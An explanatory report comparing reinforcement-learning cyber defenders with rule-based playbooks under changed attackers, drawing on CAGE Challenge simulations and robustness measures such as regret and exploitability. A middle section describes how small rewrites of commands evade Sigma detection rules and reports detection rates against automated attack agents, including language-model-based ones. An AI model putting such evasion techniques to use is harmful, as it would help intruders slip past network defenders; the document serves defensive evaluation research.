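# Testing whether learned cyber defenders stay robust when attackers change, compared with rule-based playbooks

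## Learned defenders, playbooks and the simulated networks where they are compared

Autonomous cyber defence software chooses and carries out responses to intrusions into a computer network without waiting for a person. It can follow a playbook, a set of rules that fixes which response follows which alert or condition, or it can be trained. A learned defender is a response policy produced by training, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that led to higher rewards.

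When attackers change their methods, someone has to rewrite the playbook or retrain the learned policy. Until then, the defender faces behaviour that its authors or its training did not cover. Researchers have mostly used simulated networks to study how well each kind of defender copes in the meantime.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, a November 2026 audit of one widely used simulated test, Rice, Park and Kwasinski note that playbooks in production already respond to an attack signature by isolating or reimaging a machine without human involvement. They know of no production defender whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Companies do not publish everything they run, so such defenders may exist, but the surveys cited in the audit also place learned defence at the research stage.

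Researchers use simulations partly because a half-trained policy can't safely practise on a company's live network during a real attack. An emulated network, which runs real operating systems on virtual machines, avoids that danger but is slow. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites an emulated set-up in which one practice episode lasted 20 to 30 minutes. A million such episodes, run one after another, would take at least 38 years. A simulation can run that many in a practical time because it keeps only a set of variables for each machine, such as who has access and which services run, and updates them by rule.

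### One intrusion, step by step

Most of this research uses a simulator called CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. Standen, Lucas and colleagues introduced it in *CybORG* (2021) at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. It provides one interface to both a simulated and an emulated network. TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, uses CybORG for public competitions called the CAGE Challenges. Challenge 2, from 2022, became the standard benchmark. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) count more than 35 methods developed for it.

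Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, who organised Challenge 2, set it in a factory (*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023). *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes three subnets: one has five user machines, another has three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the last has three operational hosts and one critical operational server. The attacker and defender each take one action per time step.

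The attacker starts with root access (full administrative control) on one user machine, and the defender can never evict it from there. It then lists the machines on a subnet and scans one of them to learn which services it runs. In Le and Stadler's formal model of the game, the defender can observe traces of the scan but not of the listing. The defender can monitor the whole network for suspicious activity or deploy a decoy, a fake service that an attacker can attack but never break into. A decoy takes the defender one step to set up and usually uses up at least two of the attacker's steps. It has to suit the machine's operating system, and some decoys do nothing on some hosts.

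The attacker then exploits a real service, which usually gives it user access and occasionally root access immediately. The intrusion detection system may miss the exploit, and in Le and Stadler's model a missed exploit looks the same as another scan. A defender that suspects an intrusion can spend a step on Analyse, which inspects one machine closely. If the attacker has only user access, the Remove action removes that access.

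That chance ends when the attacker escalates privileges, turning user access into root access. This step never fails in Challenge 2, and in the model it triggers no alert of its own, so the defender learns of it only by analysing the machine. Remove no longer works, but the defender can use Restore to return the machine to a known good state. Restore interrupts the machine's service, deducts a point and wipes any decoys placed there.

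The attacker repeats these moves from the user subnet through the enterprise servers to the operational server. There it can take the last action, Impact, which disrupts the factory's operations. Simulated users work on the network throughout and set off false alarms.

### A rule and a policy

A playbook rule for this network might read:

> If an alarm names a server, analyse that server. If the analysis finds an intruder with user access, remove it. If it finds root access, restore the server and put a decoy on it.

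Anyone can read the rule, predict what it will do and see its weakness. It waits for an alarm, so an exploit that the detection system misses gets no response unless another rule covers it. The organisers of Challenge 2 supplied a far simpler hand-written defender called Heuristic Restore, which considers only the latest observation and responds only with Restore. Wolk and colleagues call playbooks "brittle" compared with the potential of learned defenders, though Heuristic Restore was the only rule-based response they ran.

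A learned defender follows a policy, a function that turns each observation into an action, rather than a written playbook. The observation is a string of bits, with a few for every machine. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Highnam and colleagues, 2022) describes the 52 bits used in the first CAGE Challenge, four for each of 13 machines, which showed whether the attacker had scanned or exploited the machine and what access it had there. In Challenge 2, the policy chose from 145 actions. At each step, the simulator carries out the defender's and attacker's actions, then returns a new observation and a reward. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that tended to precede a higher total reward more likely. Most entrants used Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the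 policy.

This loop does not prescribe a style of defence. Kiely and colleagues compared the three top-ranked entries in Challenge 2, whose scores were close, and found that two relied heavily on decoys, while the third mostly analysed machines and removed the attacker before it could escalate.

Partial observability makes the task hard for both rule-based and learned defenders, because they act on alerts and never see the true state of the network. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, point out that a defender cannot even be certain an attacker is present. The best it can do in principle is to hold a belief, a probability for each possible state given everything observed so far. Challenge 2 has on the order of 10³⁹ states, so Le and Stadler approximate the belief from a sample of them. Many other learned defenders map observations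 directly to actions, so any guess about the hidden state is implicit in their trained parameters.

### How a score arises

Challenge 2 tests defenders against three scripted attackers, which follow fixed, hand-written logic and don't learn from the defender. BLine starts with knowledge of the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without that knowledge and tries to gain privileged access to every machine in a subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, to test whether the defender leaves a quiet network alone.

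Kiely and colleagues give the reward at each step as

reward = −0.1 × (h − 1) − s − r − 10 × i

where h is the number of hosts on which the attacker has root access, s is the number of servers on which it has root access, r is 1 if the defender used Restore, and i is 1 if the attacker carried out Impact on the operational server. Subtracting 1 from h excuses the defender for the foothold it cannot remove. Suppose the attacker holds its foothold, two more user machines and one server. The defender then loses 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 points at every step. Restoring the server costs one point, which the defender earns back as soon as the server has stayed clean for a step. Restoring a user machine costs as much as leaving the attacker there for ten steps, so it makes sense mainly as a way to stop the attacker from getting further.

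The score is the sum of these rewards over an episode. Zero is perfect and worse defence is more negative. The organisers ran each defender for 1,000 episodes against each attacker at lengths of 30, 50 and 100 steps. Their own baselines, which Wolk and colleagues reproduce, averaged as follows over 100 steps:

| Defender | Against BLine | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (learned) | −30.19 | −22.21 |
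| Heuristic Restore (hand-written) | −184.34 | −192.63 |
| Random actions | −726.92 | −566.41 |
| Doing nothing | −1134.03 | −972.43 |

A defender that does nothing against Meander loses almost ten points a step, which can happen only if the attacker repeatedly disrupts the operational server. Heuristic Restore prevents most of that loss. It can use Restore at most once a step, so penalties for using Restore account for at most 100 of the 192.63 points it loses. At least 92 points come from access and disruption that it failed to prevent.

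The learned baseline loses less than an eighth as much as Heuristic Restore against Meander. That margin is large, but Heuristic Restore is a very simple playbook, with no decoys, no memory and no response milder than a full restore. The result is little evidence of how a carefully written playbook would do. The competition also didn't test how its entrants would handle an unfamiliar attacker, because the scripts it used for scoring were available for training. Wolk and colleagues, who took second place, trained their defenders on a mixture of BLine and Meander, and the defenders faced both again in the evaluation.

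### CAGE Challenge 4 and other test beds

Challenge 4, which ran in 2024, is larger and more complex. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the competition's official description, five defenders protect a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Each guards its own part of the network, and they can exchange only very short messages. The number of machines and the services on them vary randomly between episodes. Each episode lasts 500 steps and passes through three mission phases that change which zones matter most.

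Actions now take time. The defender needs two steps to analyse a machine or deploy a decoy, three for Remove and five for Restore, while the attacker needs four for an exploit. The attacker can scan for services quickly, in one step with a 75% chance of raising an alert, or slowly, in three steps with a 25% chance. The attacker always keeps a foothold in a contractor's network that no defender guards, and it can gain new footholds when a simulated user opens a phishing email.

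The reward depends mainly on those users. The defenders lose points when users cannot work or reach a service, when users access a compromised service, and when the attacker carries out Impact. They lose ten points for each failed piece of local work in an operational zone with an active mission, and one point at other times. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator also deducts one point for every Restore, a penalty that the reward tables in the official description omit.

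Challenge 4 scores defenders against a scripted attacker called FiniteStateRedAgent. It tracks how far it has got with each machine (known, scanned, user access, root access), picks a machine at random and draws its next action from fixed probabilities for that stage. On a scanned machine in a subnet it has already explored, it launches an exploit with probability 0.75 and checks for decoys with probability 0.25. Once it has root access there, it is equally likely to choose Impact or degrade the service for users. KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the defenders that later work most often uses for comparison, have published scores of −193.68 and −129.53 against it. These scores are not comparable with those from Challenge 2, because Challenge 4 has longer episodes and a different reward.

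Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues built Cyberwheel, another open test bed, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It offers both simulation and emulation, and users can readily redesign its network (*Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*, 2024).

All of these are simplifications, and some have faults. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that several defender actions in the original Challenge 2 simulator did not work as intended, and that the defender's observations often missed the attacker's exploits on certain machines. They think the bugs probably influenced the strategies defenders learned. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) adds that CybORG offers fewer actions than human defenders have.

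### Why the attacker is part of the training environment

From the learned defender's side of the loop, nothing separates the network from the attacker. It acts, and then something comes back. Le and Stadler's model makes this explicit: the attacker's fixed strategy sits inside the rule that carries the network from one state to the next. In simplified notation,

P(next state | state, response) = Σₐ π(a | state) × P(next state | state, response, a)

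where a runs over the attacker's possible actions and π is the attacker's strategy, the probability that it takes action a in a given state. Training fits the policy to the left-hand side as a whole. Put in a different π and the left-hand side changes, even if every machine, service and vulnerability stays as it was. The same alert may now come from a different cause and precede a different next move.

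Kiely and colleagues found that the runner-up in Challenge 2 favoured one type of decoy against BLine, which keeps repeating its planned attack, and spread many types across the network against Meander. Each tactic suits the scripted attacker used in training, but there is no particular reason to expect either to suit a different attacker.

Foley and colleagues, who won the first CAGE Challenge, measured how much worse a policy performs against an attacker it did not train on. They trained one policy against BLine alone and another against Meander alone, then ran each against both attackers. Against Meander, the policy trained on Meander averaged −7.06 and the policy trained on BLine averaged −61.05. Against BLine, the policy trained on BLine averaged −10.80 and the policy trained on Meander averaged −38.52. Because each comparison holds the attacker constant, the gaps come from what each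 policy trained against, not from one attacker being harder to stop.

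## What it means for a defender to be robust without retraining

Foley and colleagues' cross-test gives two measures of robustness. The policy trained on BLine scored about 50 points lower when it faced Meander, which measures how much changing the attacker affected one defender. It also scored about 54 points below the policy trained on Meander, which measures how much training on the new attacker would have gained. The two numbers are close here, but in other experiments they differ enough to reverse which defender looks more robust. Someone who chooses the measure after seeing the results can often choose one that favors the defender they prefer.

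Researchers have to state a robustness claim before the experiment, including what changes. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) offers guidelines, drawn from a workshop of 25 specialists, that call for setting the success criteria and the assumptions about the attacker's goals and methods before any simulation. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work without retraining, but this refers to machines joining or leaving the network, not to changes in how the attacker behaves.

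### The expected score and six measures built on it

All the measures start from one quantity, the expected score:

J(d, a) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here d is the defender, a is the attacker, and r₁ to r_T are the rewards over an episode of T steps. E is the average over all chance events, such as false alarms, failed exploits and random choices by either side. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* uses nearly the same notation but gives later rewards less weight.

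The rules for testing a trained policy in new situations come from research on zero-shot generalisation, which means performing well outside the training set without further training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a collection of related tasks, each specified by a "context", such as the random seed that generates one level of a video game. A policy trains on one set of contexts and is scored by its expected total reward on another.

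The definition carries over to cyber defence if the attacker is the context. The defender trains against some attackers, and the tester measures J against held-out attackers, which play no part in training, tuning or choosing the defender. Kirk and colleagues leave opponents out of their survey because researchers handle them with different methods, but they note that the mathematics is the same if the opponent counts as part of the environment. Their definition requires the context to stay fixed within an episode, so an attacker that switches from stealth to speed halfway through counts as one attacker with a switching rule.

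| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over held-out attackers | Σ wᵢ × J(d, aᵢ) | How well does the defender do on average if attackers turn up in proportions wᵢ? |
| Worst over a stated set | lowest J(d, a) for any a in the set | How badly can it do against the attackers on this list? |
| Change | J(d, new) − J(d, old) | How wrong would someone be who relied on the old result? |
| Share of do-nothing loss prevented | 1 − J(d, a) / J(nothing, a) | How much of the harm this attacker would do does the defender prevent? |
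| Regret | J(dₐ, a) − J(d, a), where dₐ trained on a | How much would training on this attacker have gained? |
| Exploitability | best worst-case score of any defender − worst-case score of d | How far does its worst case fall short of the best achievable guarantee? |

The mean and worst scores both measure level, or how well the defender does against new attackers. The mean depends on how much weight each attacker gets, and nobody knows how often each kind will appear. The worst score needs no weights, but it depends on which attackers are tested. Adding an attacker can lower the worst score but never raise it, so two worst scores are comparable only if they come from the same list of attackers.

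With a single held-out attacker, level is the defender's score against that attacker. On the Challenge 2 network, the defender in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) scored −15.93 against BLine after training only on Meander, and −20.76 against Meander after training only on BLine. Calculating change or regret requires more than these two scores.

Dividing the loss a defender prevents by the loss from doing nothing puts attackers of different strengths on one scale. In the baseline results for Challenge 2, Heuristic Restore prevented 84% of the loss to BLine and 80% of the loss to Meander, while the PPO baseline prevented 97% and 98%. This share is undefined for Sleep, an attacker that does no harm, because doing nothing against it leads to no loss. The tester has to report the loss from the defender's own actions instead.

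### Why change needs regret beside it

The change in a defender's score from training to test is easy to misread. Kirk and colleagues define a "generalisation gap" as the training score minus the test score, which is this change with its sign reversed. A policy that acts at random can have a gap of zero because it does equally badly everywhere. The gap can also shrink because the new attacker happens to be weaker. Kirk and colleagues recommend the test score as the main result. They suggest using the gap to distinguish defenders whose test scores are nearly equal, and to inform users who care more about a predictable result than about the highest average.

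In *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning in security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) ran a cross-test on MiniCAGE, a lightweight version of the Challenge 2 simulator. Change and regret lead to opposite conclusions in this test. Both are calculated here from the average scores the review reports.

| Defender trained on | Score against its own attacker | Score against the other attacker | Change | Regret |
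|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLine | −19.0 | −104.1 | −85.1 | 43.1 |
| Meander | −61.0 | −79.0 | −18.0 | 60.0 |

The defender trained on Meander is far more robust when judged by change, because it already did poorly against Meander and its score had less room to drop. It is the less robust of the two when judged by regret, since a defender trained on BLine would have lost 60 fewer points. The ranking by regret is tentative because three of the four scores have 95% confidence intervals that extend 14 to 18 points either side. The difference in change is much larger than those margins.

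Regret also helps distinguish an attacker that is hard to stop from one the defender merely hasn't trained against. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained new attackers against KEEP, a learned defender, while keeping its parameters fixed. They then trained KEEP against those attackers as well as BLine and Meander.

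The researchers began with the attacker actions already in Challenge 2. The fixed KEEP scored −14.9 against BLine and −42.1 against the newly trained attacker, a drop of 27.2 points. Retraining recovered only 6.2 of those points. Unless the retraining itself fell short, most of the drop came from the new attacker being hard to stop even for a defender trained against it.

The result was very different when the attacker could also flood machines with traffic and use a stealthy exploit, which monitoring catches 10% of the time instead of 95%. The fixed KEEP scored −894.1 and the retrained KEEP scored −39.7. The fixed score alone could have meant that the new attacker was unstoppable, but the retrained score shows that KEEP was unprepared.

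Regret comes out too low, and can even be negative, if the defender used for comparison trained badly. The KEEP experiment is biased toward high regret because its attacker had trained to beat the old KEEP, not the retrained one. An attacker trained against the retrained version might have found new weaknesses.

### The worst possible attacker

Exploitability replaces the tester's list with every attacker strategy that the rules of the game allow. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard definition for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the notation used for defenders, it is

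exploitability(d) = max over d′ of [min over a of J(d′, a)] − min over a of J(d, a)

The max–min term is the best result any defender could guarantee. The other term is what this defender gets against a best response, the attacker strategy that hurts it most. Exploitability is zero when no attacker can push this defender below the best guarantee. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* describes a training method in which attacker and defender learn against each other until exploitability falls below a chosen threshold.

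A strong opponent can still be far from the worst case. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a very small version of poker used in research. The agent lost an average of 0.72 points a game to a strong general-purpose opponent, but an opponent built to beat it could win about 2.4 points a game. In networks of realistic size, nobody can compute the exact worst case, and searching for damaging attackers gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

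Exploitability is also a poor guide on its own. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program with one fatal line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Similarly, a defender with one rare, catastrophic weakness could look no better than one that does nothing.

All of these measures reflect the priorities built into the reward. Potteiger and colleagues also recorded how often the attacker disrupted the operational server. With the stealthy exploit alone, the attacker disrupted it on 71% of steps and KEEP scored −757.5. When flooding was added, disruption fell to 63% of steps, but the score worsened to −894.1. An operator who cares only about that server would consider the exploit alone the worse attack, while the average reward ranks the combined attack as worse. Hicks and colleagues therefore advise testers to report what happened on the network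 as well as the average reward.

### An invented example with three attackers

The following numbers are invented. A learned defender was trained against attacker A, and a playbook was also written with A in mind. Attackers B and C are held out. The table shows losses, which are scores with the minus sign removed, so lower is better.

| | A | B | C | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned defender | 20 | 60 | 400 | 160 | 400 |
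| Playbook | 80 | 70 | 150 | 100 | 150 |

A tester who stops after A and B and compares the size of the losses will prefer the learned defender, which loses less to both attackers. Judging by the change from A to B would instead favour the playbook, because its loss falls from 80 to 70 while the learned defender's triples from 20 to 60. An organisation that faces B is still better off with the learned defender, although that defender's advantage over the playbook has shrunk from 60 points to 10.

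Including attacker C reverses the comparison of loss levels in the playbook's favor. Across all three attackers, the playbook has a lower mean loss than the learned defender (100 against 160) and a lower worst loss (150 against 400). Its mean loss is also lower across only the held-out attackers, B and C (110 against 230).

The means give each attacker equal weight. If A and B are instead equally common and C makes up a fraction p of attacks, the learned defender's mean loss is 40(1 − p) + 400p, and the playbook's is 75(1 − p) + 150p. The two are equal when p is about 0.12. If C is rarer than that, the learned defender has the lower mean loss, although its worst case is unchanged. People who agree on every number in the table can still choose different defenders if they disagree about how common C is or how much a single disaster matters.

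The playbook lost 150 points against C and the learned defender lost 400, so at least 250 of the learned defender's lost points were avoidable. This conclusion doesn't require training a defender on C.

### How much adaptation "without retraining" allows

A defender can adapt in several ways while its trained parameters stay the same. The strictest test allows none of these, because the defender has fixed parameters and no memory and reacts only to the latest observation. The same observation always produces the same response, or the same odds of each response, whatever happened earlier in the episode.

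A looser test fixes the parameters but allows memory, as is usual for a frozen policy. The policy can still change its behaviour during an episode as it gathers evidence about its opponent. Kirk and colleagues' definition permits this because an action can depend on the whole history of the episode, though nothing may carry over to the next one. According to Potteiger and colleagues, the winner of CAGE Challenge 2 had separate policies for BLine and Meander and used a hand-written rule to choose between them during the test.

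Inference about an opponent rests on assumptions that may fail when the opponent is new. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, the defender updates its belief about whether an intrusion is under way. In simplified notation,

new belief(s′) ∝ P(alerts | s′) × Σₛ Σₐ belief(s) × π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, response, a)

where s and s′ are the old and new states and π is again the attacker's strategy. If the attacker changes and the π in the formula doesn't, the defender can go on updating its belief at every step and still be badly wrong.

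The defender may also be allowed to plan during the episode, by simulating the consequences of several responses and picking the most promising. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such planning to adjust a policy without repeating its offline training. The method relies on a model of the system that is updated when something changes, so the tester has to say who supplies the update. If the planner is given an accurate model of the new attacker, the test shows how well it uses good information but little about how it copes with surprise.

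Defenders built on language models can also receive examples or instructions. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) explains that a model trained on past incidents cannot produce responses that relate to newly discovered attack techniques, so its method retrieves current threat information for the model. Retrieval leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but if the retrieved text describes the held-out attacker, the defender has information about that attacker that a frozen policy does not receive.

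Some systems combine several of these allowances. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) fine-tunes a language model on 50,000 examples before any test incident. During an incident, the model estimates the attacker's tactic, simulates possible responses and compares the alerts it predicted with those that arrive. When they differ, a second model, GPT-5.2, revises the estimate, choosing only from a supplied list of tactics. An attacker using a listed tactic is therefore much less novel to the system than one using an unlisted tactic.

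Fine-tuning on data from the new attacker is retraining, however brief, because it changes the parameters. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to state explicitly what each agent is allowed to do. The study tested attackers rather than defenders, on a network with unfamiliar addresses. Only the meta-learning agents, which train in advance to learn quickly from a few examples, could update their parameters during the test. Agents based on language models had the highest success rate, but they also had pretrained knowledge and used more computing power at test time. Without those details, a ranking would not have separated the quality of the agents from the help they received.

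### Equal budgets for the playbook

Playbooks have an equivalent for each of these allowances. A rule that reads only the latest alert has no memory, but one with a counter, a timer or a separate branch for each suspected type of attack does, and it can change its response during an episode without being edited. A playbook could also call a simulator to compare a few scripted responses before choosing one. New entries in a threat feed that the rules already use resemble new information in a language model's prompt. Adding or editing a rule after an analyst has seen the new attacker is equivalent to retraining a learned defender.

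The learned defender and the playbook should have equal budgets for updates. If only the learned defender practises against the new attacker, or an analyst repairs only the playbook between test runs, the result partly measures the value of that update. The cleanest comparison allows no updates to either. After that, a tester can give both defenders the same information about the attacker and the same number of hours to use it, then run the test again.

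Equal budgets are hard to define exactly. An analyst may be able to write a useful rule after reading about one incident, while a training algorithm may need thousands of simulated ones. A budget of ten recorded attacks would then favour the analyst, and unlimited simulator access would favour the algorithm. There is also no agreed way to convert analysts' hours into computing time. The tester can at least report both, and choose the budget that matches what the organisation would have in the days after a new attack.

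The comparison also changes when a person can intervene during the episode. Nyberg and colleagues scored a hand-written heuristic, several learned agents and five people with experience of log analysis on one scale that combined the harm from intrusion with the disruption from defence. The heuristic stopped the attack but acted on every alert, which caused a lot of disruption. One learned agent consistently beat it. The people did best, mainly because they handled false alarms better. A playbook with an analyst ready to overrule it may therefore perform very differently from the same playbook running alone, so a tester should treat them as separate defenders.

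### Whether zero-shot robustness is the right demand

One objection is that testing a frozen defender is artificial, and that the useful property is how quickly and easily a defender adapts. Hammar and colleagues assume that security policies need frequent updates, and analysts revise playbooks too. The KEEP experiment partly supports this objection. Retraining removed more than 95% of the loss to the attacker with both new abilities, and KEEP's score worsened only a little against BLine (from −14.9 to −21.2) and Meander (from −16.8 to −18.8). Even Kirk and colleagues, who argue for zero-shot testing, expect that real deployments will often be able to relax the zero-shot requirement.

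Retraining can't prevent the damage a new attacker does before the defender is updated. Kirk and colleagues make the general point that even a policy that keeps learning must be reasonably good on the day it is deployed to be safe. In network defence, the first data about a new attacker may come from a successful intrusion. Someone then has to notice that the attack is new, work out what happened, build something to train against, retrain the defender and check the result. Potteiger and colleagues had to train an attacker that could exploit the new actions before KEEP could learn to resist it. Kirk and colleagues add that in high-stakes settings each update may require another expensive round of verification and audit.

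How much weight each side deserves depends on the number of attacks that arrive before the update is in place. A rough account of the total loss is

total loss = n × (loss per attack before the update) + m × (loss per attack after it)

where n and m are the numbers of attacks before and after. With KEEP's figures, one attack before the update costs 894.1 points, about as much as 22 attacks after it. If an organisation expects to meet the new attacker only a few times, almost everything depends on the frozen score. If the attacker will return hundreds of times and the first attempts do limited harm, the speed and quality of the update matter more. Some losses don't fit the formula at all, because no later improvement recovers stolen data.

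The reply seems to me the stronger argument for what to test first, but it doesn't justify testing nothing else.

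## Building a playbook that makes the comparison fair

A learned defender can look robust only because the playbook it is compared with is poor. A playbook's performance against a new attacker depends on what its author let it read, remember and do, so a tester has to build it with as much care as the learned policy.

### What a playbook contains

*CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a 2023 specification from the industry standards body OASIS, defines a playbook as a workflow of security actions that follow a logical process. A person, a schedule or an event can start it. CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is a machine-readable format for exchanging playbooks. The documentation from S4E, a security company whose playbooks follow the standard, lists the main parts of a playbook as triggers, steps (such as actions, conditions and parallel branches), and the commands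 that carry out each step.

A playbook for a compromised server might start when the intrusion detection system raises an alert, then check the alert's severity, isolate the server and ask an analyst to approve wiping it. Mern, Hatch and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems*, note that most playbooks in use leave crucial decisions to a human analyst. Removing the approval step makes the simulated defender faster than the one the organisation really has, but keeping it requires the tester to simulate the analyst's delays and mistakes.

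The CACAO format has separate playbook types for investigating an incident, limiting the damage, restoring systems and deceiving the attacker. Together they cover everything a defender can do in the CAGE Challenges, and one playbook can call another, so the format doesn't limit a rule-based defender to a single response. OASIS warns that most shared playbooks need changes before they will work in another organisation. Comparing an unmodified generic playbook with a policy trained on the network it defends would therefore be unfair.

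### How a changed attacker gets past the rules

The simplest way for a playbook to fail is for its trigger never to fire. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, measured how easily an attacker can cause this. They studied Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that organisations load into the systems that gather and search their security logs. They used all 292 rules that watch for suspicious programs starting on Windows, as of 4 February 2021.

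For each rule, the researchers tried to run the malicious command it describes on a Windows 10 machine and confirmed that the rule matched. They then looked for another way to write the command. An evasion counted only if the new version did exactly the same thing and matched no additional Sigma rule. Small changes were enough to evade detection. For example, one rule searches for the network address 127.0.0.1, which an attacker can also write as the single number 2130706433. Others fail if the attacker adds quotation marks, reorders the options or swaps an option for its synonym.

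Uetz and colleagues analysed 292 rules. They fully evaded 110 and partly evaded another 19, or 44% in total. They suspected that 51 more were evadable but couldn't confirm it. Another 12 rules were broken and failed to detect what they were written to detect.

These percentages are for individual rules, not whole intrusions. An intrusion involves many actions, and catching one of them may be enough. The percentages are also dated, since the Sigma community continuously revises its rules. The underlying problem remains, because nobody can write a pattern for every variation of a command.

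Detection can vary widely with the attacker even when the detector stays the same. *ZERO-APT* (2026) tested four automated attack systems against a detector that combines Sigma rules with a language model. The detector's true-positive rate, the share of malicious activity it flagged, was about 72% for Aurora, 40% for PentestGPT, 32% for Claude Code and 31.4% for ZERO-APT. A playbook tuned on alerts triggered by Aurora would therefore receive far fewer alerts when ZERO-APT attacks. The attackers' success rates ran in the opposite order, from 20% for Aurora to 77% for ZERO-APT, but four attackers are too few to establish that evading detection caused the success.

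When an attacker avoids triggering an alert, a learned defender that reads the same alerts as the playbook loses the same information. It gains an advantage only if it can use other evidence, such as a pattern of weaker alerts on neighbouring machines, and a well-written rule may be able to use that evidence too.

Machine learning can also improve a playbook's trigger without changing its response. Uetz and colleagues built a detector that learns from Sigma rules and harmless events, then flags events that resemble a rule without matching it. In a test with four weeks of logs from a network of more than 50,000 users, it caught 70% of 512 hand-made evasions with no false alerts. A playbook that used these extra alerts would still be a playbook, because people would have written its responses.

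Better-designed triggers also help. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) treats an email rule as more likely to survive small changes in an attack if it uses fuzzy matching or behavioural signals, such as how often an organisation receives mail from a sender. This assessment is based on how the rules look and does not measure how often attackers evade them.

A trigger can also fire too late. In Challenge 2, removing an intruder works only until the attacker gains root access. A rule that waits for a second alert may work against a slow attacker but act after a fast one already has root. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) describes a delay that no response rule can avoid. On its test network, an attacker can rewrite a script that the system runs as root at set times. Nothing raises an alert until the script next runs, so neither a playbook nor a learned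 defender can detect the change before then.

The third failure is a trigger that fires on the wrong event. In Du and Kiekintveld's example, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks just like an attacker's. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by deliberately raising alerts on an unimportant machine. In Challenge 4, a playbook that restores whichever machine raised the latest alert could then occupy an agent for five steps, long enough for the attacker to complete a four-step exploit against a server.

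### Weak playbooks in published comparisons

Heuristic Restore, the memoryless one-response rule from Challenge 2, scored a total of −823.89 across all three attackers and all three episode lengths, while the PPO baseline scored −95.47. Wolk and colleagues liken the rule to responding immediately to a known alert. Because it never adapted to the original attacker, a defender this crude can still look stable when the attacker changes, as it did against their unseen attacker.

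Mern and colleagues made an early and much clearer case that learned defence is robust. They simulated an industrial network with 33 computers and 50 controllers that run physical equipment, in episodes of up to 5,000 hours. Against the attacker used in training, the learned defender and the playbook both kept every controller running. The learned defender caused less disruption, with an average disruption score of 0.15 per step against the playbook's 0.21.

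The researchers then made the attacker more aggressive without retraining anything. The attacker now moved on after taking over one computer instead of three, and attacked after finding far fewer controllers. In 100 episodes, the learned defender still lost no controllers, while the playbook ended with an average of 0.45 offline. In another test, the researchers made the attacker progressively better at hiding its traces. Both defenders eventually failed, but the playbook failed sooner and more sharply.

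Unlike many later comparisons, this one measured what happened when the attacker changed. But the two defenders differed in more than whether their responses came from people or training. The playbook reacted to single alerts of three types. A statistical filter fitted to 1,000 practice episodes gave the learned defender a running estimate of how each computer had been compromised. Mern and colleagues had also tuned the learned defender's training settings with a systematic search.

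A hand-written rule that used the same filter did worse than random actions, with an average return of 1,970.5 against 2,071.9. It lost 5.6 controllers per episode even to the familiar attacker and caused almost twice as much disruption as the playbook. Good information clearly doesn't make up for a badly chosen rule. The comparison still lacks a rule that uses the filter and has tuned thresholds, so nobody can tell how much of the learned defender's robustness came from learning and how much from the filter.

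One defence of simple baselines is that real playbooks are simple too. Mern and colleagues add that nobody could write a playbook for every combination of alerts and actions in their simulation. A simple playbook is a reasonable baseline for an organisation that wants to know whether a learned defender would improve on what it runs today. But it can't show that learned responses are more robust than written ones in general. That would require a playbook that uses the same inputs as the learned defender and that someone has seriously tried to make good.

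### How to write a strong baseline

For a fair comparison, the playbook needs the same information and actions as the learned defender. The tester lists everything the learned defender receives at each step, including memory and any estimates from a filter, and makes all of it available to the playbook. If the learned defender can deploy decoys or wait, the playbook needs those options too.

A playbook doesn't need much memory to improve on Heuristic Restore. Rice and colleagues wrote several rule defenders for Challenge 4 as controls in their audit. One analyses a machine after its first alert, then restores it after a second alert since the last Restore or as soon as a malicious file is confirmed. A variant uses spare steps to put decoys on servers. Each needs little more than a counter for every machine, but unlike Heuristic Restore, it doesn't restore a machine after a single false alarm.

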